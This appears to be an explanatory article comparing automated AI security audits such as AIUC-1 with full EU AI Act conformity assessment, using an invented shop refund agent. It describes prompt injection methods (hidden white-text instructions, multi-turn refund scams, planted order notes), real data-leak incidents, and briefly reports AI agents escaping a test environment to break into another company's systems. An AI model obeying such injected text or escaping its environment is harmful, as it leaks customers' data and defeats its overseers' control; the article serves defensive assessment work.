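# Third-party security checks on AI products before launch: automated audits and full conformity assessment compared

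## What an outside check before launch is

In a third-party security check, a body independent of both the maker and the buyer examines an AI product and reports a conclusion. Security here means resistance to attack, misuse and loss of data. There are two main kinds of check. In an automated audit, which can take only days, software attacks the product and scores most of the results, with little human judgement per case. In a full conformity assessment, which can take months, people compare the product, its documentation and often its maker's internal procedures with written requirements.

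Lawmakers and companies disagree about which of these, if either, an AI product should have to pass before it goes on sale. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, describes a range of proposals. Some call for independent audits of particular uses, others for private organisations that certify models against specific claims, and others for a government body that would approve AI systems before release.

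### A customer-service agent and its weak points

In an invented example, a small software company sells online shops an AI agent that answers customers' email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order in the shop's database and, if the complaint seems fair, issues a refund of up to $200 without human approval. It runs on a large language model that the company rents from a big AI developer. Every three weeks or so, the company ships an update, which may be reworded instructions, a new tool or a newer model.

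An assessor could examine the language model alone, the whole product, or the companies behind it, and can reach different conclusions about each. If ordinary code in the product caps every refund, even a model that attackers fool easily may do little harm. A model that refuses hostile requests in a chat window may still do damage once it can log in to a database and pay out money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, calls judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". It adds that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

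The easiest way to attack the agent is through its inbox, because anyone can email the shop. An attacker can use prompt injection, which is text hidden in material that an AI system reads, written to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a complaint about a broken kettle might include white text on a white background telling the agent to reply with the names and addresses of the last fifty customers.

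Researchers have attacked real products in much the same way. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reported an attack on an agent that ran on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building such agents. The agent disclosed whole customer records from Salesforce, a widely used sales database, and Microsoft then patched the flaw. In April 2026 an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described similar flaws in Copilot Studio and in Agentforce, Salesforce's own agent platform. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026), an attacker could extract company data through a public web form. Both companies issued patches. Five months later Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, described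 SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that again exposed customer data in Agentforce through prompt injection. Products like these may still have other flaws after a patch.

A successful injection can lead to leaked data or misuse of the agent's tools. *When AI Agents Take Actions*, a trade article from CX Today, describes how a well-crafted prompt could lead an agent to skip an identity check or pay a refund outside the shop's limits. This scenario is hypothetical, but it relies on the same mechanism as the attacks above, applied to an agent with a payment tool.

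A different threat is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from the big developer's servers. A thief who copied them could run the model without the filters that either company had put around it. Testing the agent with hostile emails would not reveal that a server was badly guarded. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and think there are likely similar cases that the public does not know about.

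### Who does the checking

The standard vocabulary for these checks comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published by the two main international standards organisations. It classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. A software company that attacks its own agent before release is doing first-party assessment. A shop that tries the agent out before buying it is doing second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the result.

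An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, so hiring a security firm does not by itself produce a third-party check. ISO/IEC lists regulators that implement product-safety law among the organisations that represent users, so a regulator's own test is a second-party one. Independence is defined as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, with no mention of payment. A laboratory can therefore take the maker's fee and remain a third party, as long as the maker does not direct its work.

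### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Suppose an assessor sends the agent 2,000 hostile emails and counts how many result in an unearned refund. That count divided by 2,000 is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed under stated rules. Security people also call this work red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would.

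Inspection depends more on the person doing it. An inspector examines the product and determines whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. For example, an engineer might read through the agent's database permissions and decide whether they are wider than its job needs.

ISO/IEC defines an audit as gathering information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far a product meets specified requirements. Many "AI audits" are tests by this definition, because nobody defined the requirements before they started. If a firm reports a 3% attack success rate, nobody can say whether the agent passed unless someone decided beforehand what rate is tolerable. The choice of requirements also limits what an audit can achieve. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that mandates audits of AI hiring tools, and judges the law's scope too narrow to have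 changed employers' behaviour much.

Certification is the final step, in which a third party states that the evidence has demonstrated conformity. When the maker issues that statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. ISO/IEC notes that neither statement is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

Accreditation applies to the assessor, not to the AI agent being assessed. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which attests that an assessor meets the standards for a specific activity. A laboratory's accreditation to test radio equipment does not show that it can test AI agents. The accreditation body must operate on a not-for-profit basis and may not offer the services sold by the assessors it accredits. Member states also designate organisations, called notified bodies, to carry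 out third-party conformity assessment under a particular EU law.

A product can undergo a "conformity assessment" without an outsider looking at it, though many people take the term to mean that one has. ISO/IEC defines the term as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", the EU regulation defines it in nearly the same way, and neither definition specifies who does the demonstrating. For example, only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the CE mark to European goods, and by doing so the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity.

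The same holds for AI. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, show in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. For most of the uses the Act lists, including employment and education, the procedure is internal control, in which the maker assesses its own product and declares that it conforms. The customer-service agent would probably not be classed as high-risk and so would need no conformity assessment.

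### How much the assessor can see

Two equally skilled and independent assessors may reach different conclusions if one has more access to the product. With black-box access, an assessor sees only inputs and outputs, such as incoming emails and the resulting replies and refunds. With white-box access, the assessor also sees the model's weights and its internal workings as it processes each message.

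Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, but writers define it differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the term for a partial view of the model itself, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the records of the deployed product, without the weights: its logs, its system prompt (the maker's standing instructions to the model) and a trace of every tool call. The second meaning suits the customer-service agent better, since the company selling it rents the model and has no weights to show. Schemes also differ on the model's written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, which Charnock and colleagues allow under black-box access and Brundage and colleagues count as grey-box.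 A buyer who reads that an audit was "grey-box" should therefore ask what the assessor saw.

The product's logs can change a verdict. For example, an agent might pull forty customers' records in response to a hostile email, then send a polite refusal. A tester who saw only the reply would think the agent had passed, but the tool trace would show that it had pulled the records.

White-box access also allows attacks on the model's internal state, and Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that these can uncover dangerous behaviour that questioning from outside misses. It also brings the assessor closer to being able to copy the model. To reduce that risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest having assessors work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues add a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, which covers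 material such as source code, training details, documentation and organisational records. A full conformity assessment relies heavily on outside-the-box access, while an automated audit can often be done without it.

Extra access does not help equally with every question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They then varied how far into the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results depended on the task:

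- To estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the model's insides.
- To catch a developer who had reported the model's response to a different input, a view of the insides was decisive.
- To detect lies in the replies of four large language models, the first hidden layer that the auditor could see was crucial and the rest added little. On kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training, more access was not always better.

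The first two tasks used small classifiers trained for the purpose, and none of the three involved prompt injection, so the findings apply to the customer-service agent only by analogy. Wrongful refunds are outward behaviour, so testing the agent on a few thousand more emails would probably help the assessor count them more than inspecting the weights would. Checking whether the company has shown the assessor a safer agent than the one it sells is closer to the second task, and more emails alone may never settle that question.

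Outside evaluators usually get the least access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) associates black-box access with external researchers and full access with internal teams, and Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators could only send queries and read the replies. Even a serious incident may not change this much. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An assessor checking a product before launch also has to negotiate time, scope, access to the model and redactions.

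### The two kinds of check side by side

The table compares the two checks as they might apply to the customer-service agent. The durations are rough. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments of AI rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, compared with months for certification in aviation or nuclear safety. Full third-party assessment of AI products is too new to have a settled length.

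| | Automated audit | Full third-party conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The running agent, or the model alone | The agent, its technical documentation and often the maker's quality system |
| Evidence | Responses to hundreds or thousands of attacks | Documents, records, inspections and test results |
| Duration | Days | Probably months |
| Judge | Software, often another AI model, with people checking some cases | Human assessors applying written requirements |
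| Result | Attack success rates and a list of the attacks that worked | A certificate with a stated scope, or a refusal |
| After an update | Run the attacks again | Decide whether the change is large enough to reopen some or all of the assessment |

The last row matters a good deal for a product that changes every three weeks, and it is one reason opinion is split four ways on what to require. Some would require fast, frequent automated audits, an approach associated with AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Others want an outside body to complete a full conformity assessment before sale, at least where a failure could do serious harm. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the developer as well as its products, and propose AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Opponents of any compulsory check before launch would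 leave testing to makers and their customers, and use the law to deal with failures when they happen.

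## The case for fast automated audits, repeated often

The company that sells the customer-service agent ships an update every three weeks. If an outside assessment took six months, the company would release eight newer versions before the assessor finished the first. Supporters of automated audits think the assessor would be describing a product that nobody uses any more. They would rather have software attack the running agent for a few days, and repeat the attack after each important change.

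Their best-known example is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that an American startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) gives the reasoning behind it. An agent may go through hundreds of cycles of deciding and acting before a person sees any output, if anyone does. Its behaviour can shift with the context, the tools it has and the replies it gets from other systems. Sigman concludes that a static risk assessment is not enough, and that someone has to examine the specific agent in the setting where it works.

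A review of documents can miss this kind of problem. The company might have a sensible refund policy, a well-kept list of risks and staff trained in both, while its agent still obeys instructions hidden in white text in a customer's complaint. ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, would not necessarily reveal this because, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it targets the management system and not the agent's behaviour.

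Testing only the rented language model is no substitute for testing the product built on it, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

Supporters also argue that small firms can afford automated tests. If a test conversation costs five cents in model fees, 2,000 of them cost $100, and the company can repeat them after the next update for another $100. Setup is the expensive part, but engineers do most of it only once. A reviewer who reads documents and interviews staff costs nearly as much the second time as the first. The US government is seeking similar savings with FedRAMP 20x, its attempt to automate more of the security approval of cloud services.

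Repeat tests bring savings, but a whole certification also takes an outside auditor's time and several weeks of staff work, so a small firm may still be unable to afford one. The companies that have announced AIUC-1 certificates include KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms, and UiPath, a large maker of office automation software. Their certificates are little evidence of whether a company of twelve people could manage the process.

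Many of the people who argue for AIUC-1 have a stake in it. Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that sells AIUC-1 audits. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that official standards have not kept up with agents and that companies are left to improvise, "usually poorly", and its writer belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1. Their reasoning about fast-changing products holds up regardless of who offers it, but their confidence that AIUC-1 solves the problem deserves more caution.

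### How an automated audit runs

The assessor and the company first agree on what is under test. For the customer-service agent, they write down the model version, the standing instructions, the order database, the refund tool with its $200 limit, and the accounts the agent logs in with. AIUC recommends recording all of these, along with the "operating envelope", its term for the tasks, users, tools and limits within which the agent may work. People also have to set the pass mark at this stage. This can't be left to software, because it depends on how much the shop is willing to lose. They might decide that the agent fails if a single attack in 2,000 leads to an unearned refund, or they might tolerate two.

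Next, the company's engineers connect the assessor's software to a test copy of the agent. They fill the copy's database with invented customers and give the refund tool play money. Giving a few customers unique names helps the software spot leaks immediately, because it can search every reply for those names. The copy needs the same tools and permissions as the real agent. If the engineers leave out the refund tool to save time, no attack can produce a wrongful refund, and the agent will look safer than it is. Testing the live product would avoid this mismatch, but a successful attack would move real money.

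Automation saves the most work in generating the attacks. The software usually starts from a library of known tricks that people have collected or written, and an AI model adapts them to the target. If told that the agent serves a shop selling kitchen goods, the model might write complaints about broken kettles and late parcels, each with instructions to the agent hidden in white text, in an attachment or in another language. When an attack partly works, the model can write twenty variants of it far faster than a human tester could.

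Some attacks need several messages. For example, the attacking model might pose as a customer and ask about the returns policy, then mention that a member of staff has already agreed to an exception, and then ask the agent to pay "as arranged". It reads each reply before writing the next email. Other scenarios target the agent's tools. The tester might hide an instruction in the notes field of an order, where the agent will find it while helping an innocent customer. AIUC wants the tests to cover unauthorised tool use, data leaks, harmful or out-of-scope replies, dealings with other agents, and whether the system recovers after something goes wrong.

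The software then scores the results in one of two ways. It can apply a fixed rule when the harm leaves a clear trace, for example by counting refunds in the test database on orders that did not qualify. A fixed rule is too crude when the harm lies in the meaning of a reply, because a reply can give away a customer's address without using the word "address". In those cases, the software passes the conversation to a second AI model, the judge, with written instructions about what counts as a failure.

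Judging models make mistakes, and even small error rates matter when there are many tests. Suppose five of 2,000 attacks succeed, and the judge catches all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. About 20 of its 25 alarms will be false. People therefore need to read the flagged conversations and a sample of the unflagged ones, since a judge can also miss a failure.

Scorers should look at what the agent did before reading its explanation. AIUC advises against treating a model's written reasoning as authoritative, because it may differ from the steps the model took. AIUC prefers records of the data the agent retrieved, the tools it called and the permissions it used.

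After scoring, the company repairs the agent, mostly through ordinary engineering. It might reword the agent's instructions, add a filter that strips hidden text from emails, or move the refund check out of the language model and into plain code. The assessor then repeats the attacks that worked, along with new variants, because a repair can block one exact wording and leave the weakness in place. The assessor should also send ordinary emails from honest customers, because an agent that refuses every request would pass every security test but be useless to the shop.

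The final report gives the success rate for each kind of attack, lists the attacks that worked before and after repair, and identifies the version tested. The buyer must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Software may run nearly all of the attacks and do most of the scoring overnight, but people choose the scope, build the test copy, set the pass mark, check the doubtful cases and fix the agent. Much of that work carries over to the next update, so the second round can be much faster than the first.

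### Tools that anyone can run

Several free, open-source tools do parts of this job. NVIDIA's Garak sends a language model large batches of known attack prompts and looks for failures such as leaked data or replies that break the model's rules. Microsoft's PyRIT is better suited to long conversations, in which one model sends attacks and another scores the replies. Promptfoo writes attacks tailored to a description of an application. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is closest to the customer-service case. It places an agent in a simulated workplace with email and banking tools, hides hostile instructions in the data the agent reads, and measures whether the attack works and whether the agent still completes its assigned task.

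*Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* describes a smaller kit of 209 security tests designed for AIUC-1 itself. They include checks of how an agent handles hostile input, whether it reveals too much in its output and whether it makes unsafe tool calls. The kit's makers claim to cover 15 of 20 AIUC-1 requirements. The full standard has about fifty, so even by their count the kit leaves most of it untested.

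A company that runs any of these tools on its own agent is doing first-party assessment, however good the tool is. The tools still help with third-party checks because outsiders can use them to repeat a test cheaply, and companies can use them to find obvious security holes before paying anyone to look.

### What AIUC-1 requires

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC emerged in July 2025 with $15 million of initial funding and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. The security requirements address risks such as prompt injection, and the reliability requirements address problems including invented answers and unauthorised tool calls. For accountability, an assessor would check that a named person approves the agent and that there is a plan for when it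 fails.

Published counts of AIUC-1's requirements differ slightly. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) gave the number as 51 in March and mentioned that an update that quarter had merged two. Zeltser writes of more than fifty controls. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so an exact count can quickly go out of date. Some requirements also contain several numbered controls, so two people may count different things.

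The number of tests is vaguer still. UiPath announced its certificate in March 2026 and cited "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", according to *AIUC-1*, a wiki page on ai-era.pages.dev. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and Schellman, mention only thousands of simulated attacks. A buyer can't learn much from either figure without some idea of how varied the attacks were, since two thousand rewordings of one trick would be a weaker test than two hundred different tricks.

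AIUC and an outside auditor split the work of certification. As Sigman describes the process, it starts with deciding which agents to assess. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies, documents and safeguards, and help the company close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent, testing for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented answers and harmful replies. The auditor then examines the evidence and determines whether the agent and its controls conform to the standard, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

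In February 2026, Schellman became the first firm authorised to do the auditor's part (Schellman, 2026). Others have followed, including BSI, the British standards company, and Sensiba, an American accounting firm with provisional status. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, which raises questions of trust beyond the design of the tests.

This process takes longer than the few days an automated audit needs. Sigman gives a typical range of four to eight weeks, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, gives four to ten. Both ranges are still short compared with the months a full conformity assessment would probably take, and they include time to fix any problems found in the first review. But a company that updates its agent every three weeks could ship two or three new versions before the certificate arrived.

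The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every three months. Quarterly testing is less frequent than the argument for repeated audits calls for, because the company in the example would ship about four updates between tests, and any of them could reopen a security hole that the last test had found closed. Four tests a year are still better than one. AIUC also advises financial firms to reassess the affected parts of a system whenever someone makes a material change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. If the company followed that advice, it would test after most updates, and the quarterly schedule would matter less.

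### Why AIUC-1 is a hybrid

AIUC-1 includes a review of documents, though people often bring it up as the alternative to slow document reviews. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the auditor's job as an "Operational Controls Audit", covering the company's governance, policies, processes and controls. By the definitions in ISO/IEC 17000, AIUC-1 therefore combines testing with inspection and audit, and ends in certification. It is closer to a small conformity assessment that contains a large automated test than to a purely automated audit.

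A hypothetical case in AIUC's submission shows how the parts work together. An agent might try to pay an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The table lists the evidence that the company and the assessor would gather.

| AIUC-1 control | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that restrict the agent to approved tools and check its requests | How the company built the control |
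| D003.2 | Limits on the rate or size of transactions | How the company built the control |
| D003.3 | Records of the agent's tool calls | How the company built the control |
| D003.4 | Human approval for sensitive actions, where the company has chosen to add it | How the company built the control |
| D004.1 | Attempts to trigger unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and push the agent outside its role | Independent test |

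Only the last row is an attack on the agent. The other four matter because a test can show that an attack failed without showing why. Suppose none of 2,000 hostile emails produces a wrongful refund. A cap in the payment code may have blocked the refunds, and it will also hold against the next 2,000 emails. Or the model may have happened to refuse each time, and a new version could behave differently. An auditor who reads the configuration can find out which in an hour.

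The tests can also reveal failures that the audit would miss. A policy may state that the agent must never send one customer's details to another, and an auditor could confirm that the policy exists, that a manager signed it and that staff have read it. None of this would stop a well-written prompt injection. It therefore makes sense to combine the two kinds of evidence. AIUC-1 does so, which counts against the claim that automated tests are enough on their own.

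Parts of the standard depend on paperwork more than its supporters suggest. The notes to the *AIUC-1* podcast claim that auditors cannot turn this certification into a cheap commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or it doesn't. That may be right about prompt injection, but Zeltser warns that the safety and society areas include matters of judgement, where a company can satisfy a requirement with documentation alone. He advises buyers to ask what testing was done in those areas. Aguardic also separates the requirements that software can enforce from those that need evidence produced by people.

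Even a certificate backed by strong tests has limits. When KPMG won AIUC-1 certification for one of its agents, a KPMG executive told CFO Dive that this was "evidence of rigor" and did not eliminate risk. How much clean test results should reassure a buyer depends on how hard the attackers in those tests tried.

### Joining forces with the accountants

In October 2026 the certification moved closer to traditional auditing when AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, a report on a service company's general controls under rules that the AICPA governs. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they trust a software supplier with their data. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*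 (2026) reports the partners' sales claim that their offering is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, though "comprehensive" is a strong word for it.

Still, there is a practical reason to combine SOC 2 and AIUC-1. A SOC 2 report might show the shop whether the software company controls who can log in to its servers and removes the accounts of staff who leave. According to Zeltser, SOC 2 does not cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 addresses, such as prompt injection. An attacker can get at the same customer records through a badly guarded server or agent, so a buyer would reasonably want to know about both.

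The combination may spread quickly, since many software companies already pay for a SOC 2 report and the accountants who write these reports can offer it to their clients. Other bodies have begun to treat AIUC-1 as an established credential. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, added it to its public registry of assessed providers in June. In November the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

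AIUC-1 remains voluntary, and AIUC has not asked regulators to impose it. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommended independent review for high-risk uses of AI in finance and said that firms should be free to use any suitable framework or equivalent method. The company disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence", in which many buyers make the same mistake. That risk would be greater if a law required every agent to pass the same automated test before it could be sold.

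### The vendor chooses what to certify

The company seeking the certificate chooses which agent to submit. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, and that the vendor also has discretion over which tools, data and surroundings the assessment covers. The software company in the example could seek certification for a version of its agent that drafts replies for a person to send, while still selling the version that pays refunds by itself. The company would not have lied, but a hurried shop owner might never notice the difference.

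A certificate can be narrow in scope even when nobody means to mislead. KPMG's certificate covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's own staff by voice to gather their expertise. This agent seems less risky than one with access to a payment system, and its certificate gives no information about other agents KPMG may use. Yet people will remember that "KPMG is certified", because news reports and sales pages tend to name the company.

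The objection has partial answers. Sigman, an auditor who sells the service, writes that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest ones, meaning those with the most freedom to act, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. This describes common practice, and a vendor with a weak product has good reason to depart from it. AIUC wants any assurance to state its scope and limitations openly. It also tells financial firms to check that their own installation is properly set up, because a supplier's certificate does not by itself show this. A buyer who follows that advice still has to do much of the work that the certificate was supposed to save.

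AIUC's founders also argue that because the company insures AI agents, it may bear some of the cost if an agent it certified causes losses. Zeltser reports this as their answer to a broader complaint about incentives, since the same company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the policy. The argument has some force when the policy and the certificate cover the same agent, because an insurer has good reason to test what it insures, but it doesn't apply to an agent that the vendor has left out of both.

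In the meantime, Zeltser suggests that the shop owner ask the vendor which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and ask to see the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate. If the vendor answers only "our agent", the owner should find out whether that agent had a refund tool when AIUC attacked it.

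## The case for full conformity assessment before sale

Vendors can sell without an AIUC-1 certificate, and those who want one choose which agent to submit. Supporters of compulsory assessment would take both choices away, at least for products that could seriously hurt someone. The maker could not sell such a product until an outside body had approved it.

Part of the argument for full assessment is that some harms can't be undone. If the customer-service agent pays an undeserved refund, the shop loses at most $200 and can lower the cap the next day. But suppose a company sells stadiums a face-recognition system that compares everyone at the gate with a list of banned fans. A false match could get an innocent person arrested. A thief who copied the database of faces could keep using it indefinitely, because people can't change their faces the way they change a password. Fixing the system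 quickly after launch would do little for these victims.

Market pressure is also weak. A stadium manager can try the system for an afternoon but can't find out which photographs the maker trained it on or how the maker handles complaints of false matches. The fans know even less, and they didn't choose the product.

Attacking the running system might not uncover these problems either. If the maker's training photographs include few dark-skinned women, and its test photographs come from the same collection, the system could score 99% overall and still misidentify those women far more often than other people. An assessor who read how the maker gathered its data might spot the gap in a morning. Testing the software also can't show whether the steward at the gate has the time and authority to overrule a match.

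Jacobs and colleagues make a stronger claim about systems that keep learning after sale or whose workings are opaque. They argue that examining such a product without also examining the organisation behind it is inconclusive, because the product's behaviour may change after the inspection. It then matters how the company notices and responds to such changes, and only continued surveillance can show whether the company follows its own procedures.

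### What the AI Act demands of a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two ways. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires third-party assessment of the product. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system on this list can be exempt if its role is minor, such as tidying up work that a person has already done.

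The maker of a high-risk system must:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life
- train and test it on suitable data, and look for bias
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- tell buyers how to use the system and where it is unreliable
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15 of the Act covers the last of these duties. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, make the system resilient to errors and protect it against attack. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists attacks that defences should address where appropriate. An attacker may tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components (model poisoning). Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause a mistake, such as patterned glasses that make one face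 match another. Confidentiality attacks extract secrets, perhaps including faces from the training set.

Article 15 does not mention prompt injection by name, though "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" seems broad enough to include it. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, points out that the duty is proportionate, so defences need only suit the risks and circumstances. Article 15 sets no minimum number of test attacks and no maximum success rate, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same system passes.

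The maker also needs a quality management system under Article 17, which means written policies and procedures for areas such as design, testing, data, incident reports and who is responsible for what. It must include a plan for monitoring the product after sale. For the stadium system, an assessor might look for the procedure for handling a fan's complaint about a false match, and for the name of the person who can withdraw a faulty version.

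Annex IV of the Act requires the technical file to explain the product's main design choices, where its data came from, the arrangements for human oversight and the cybersecurity measures, and to include signed and dated test reports. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

### Most makers on the list may assess themselves

*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out who assesses what. "Common specifications" in the table are technical rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.

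| System | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Face recognition at a stadium | The maker chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | The same system | A notified body |
| The other seven headings of Annex III | Software that sifts job applications | Internal control |
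| A product under the laws in Section A of Annex I | A medical device | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added |

If a biometric system that needs outside assessment is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the maker of the job-application software checks its own quality system and technical file, checks that it developed the product as the file describes, and then signs a declaration of conformity. If the software unfairly marks down applicants over fifty, no outsider has to look for the problem before the first employer uses the software. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only one assessment of the quality system, with no equivalent of a notified body's later audits.

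The current law therefore gives only limited support to people who want outside assessment of most high-risk AI. The Commission can require assessment by a notified body for the other seven headings, but it must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough staff and resources.

The product route also has gaps. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no third-party assessment even when they carry a high medical risk. AI built into an exempt device therefore falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so its maker doesn't have to meet the requirements for that class or undergo an outside check.

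The EU closed one gap in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Some product laws had allowed an assessor to examine a device without examining its maker's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's draft would, in some cases, let an assessor examine the quality system but not the AI. The final text requires an assessment of both.

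### What a notified body reads, tests and may demand

If the stadium company has applied only part of the relevant standards, it needs a notified body. It may choose the body, but must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another one. This should stop it from applying to several bodies at once and using the most favourable assessment.

The notified body decides whether the company's quality system satisfies Article 17 and whether the technical file shows that the product meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, from the same online edition, gives it considerable powers:

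- It can have full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for its task.
- It can demand more evidence or further tests from the maker.
- If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It can obtain the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have failed.
- It can enter the premises where the maker designs, develops and tests the system.

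This is far more than most outside evaluators of AI get. The stadium company's assessor could count the dark-skinned women in the training photographs, then ask for separate error rates. If the training data fails the requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again, and can't just add a warning to the instructions.

However, assessors get access to the model itself only as a last resort, so they may finish an assessment without looking inside it. It is also unclear how hard notified bodies will test. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a planned standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the stages of an assessment and the evidence needed for each requirement, which could reduce differences between assessors.

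If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the product and states any conditions. If the product fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons. After certification, auditors periodically check the quality system and may test the product again.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for outside assessments of certain high-risk systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of those built into very large online platforms. Parliament and Council require the Commission to entrust these assessments to notified bodies, which the maker still pays directly.

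### When a certified product changes

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, and renewal requires a reassessment. A company that shipped an update every three weeks would release about 70 versions in four years.

The Act requires another full assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the product's intended purpose. If a notified body issued the certificate, the maker must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to start a new assessment or to examine only the change and add a supplement to the certificate.

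Makers can also get changes assessed in advance. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker planned and documented them at the first one. The stadium company might write that its system will vary the score needed for a match from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the light, and provide test results for that range. The system could then use any score in that range without a new assessment. A drop to 0.80 would fall outside the plan and would probably produce many more false matches.

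Planning changes in advance partly answers the complaint that certificates describe versions of a product that nobody uses any more. It works best when engineers know what will change. A company that doesn't know which language model it will rent next spring can't give an assessor much to approve. Even an honest plan won't help if the product changes without anyone noticing, so assessors also need technical ways to detect changes.

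### Where the European system stood in late 2026

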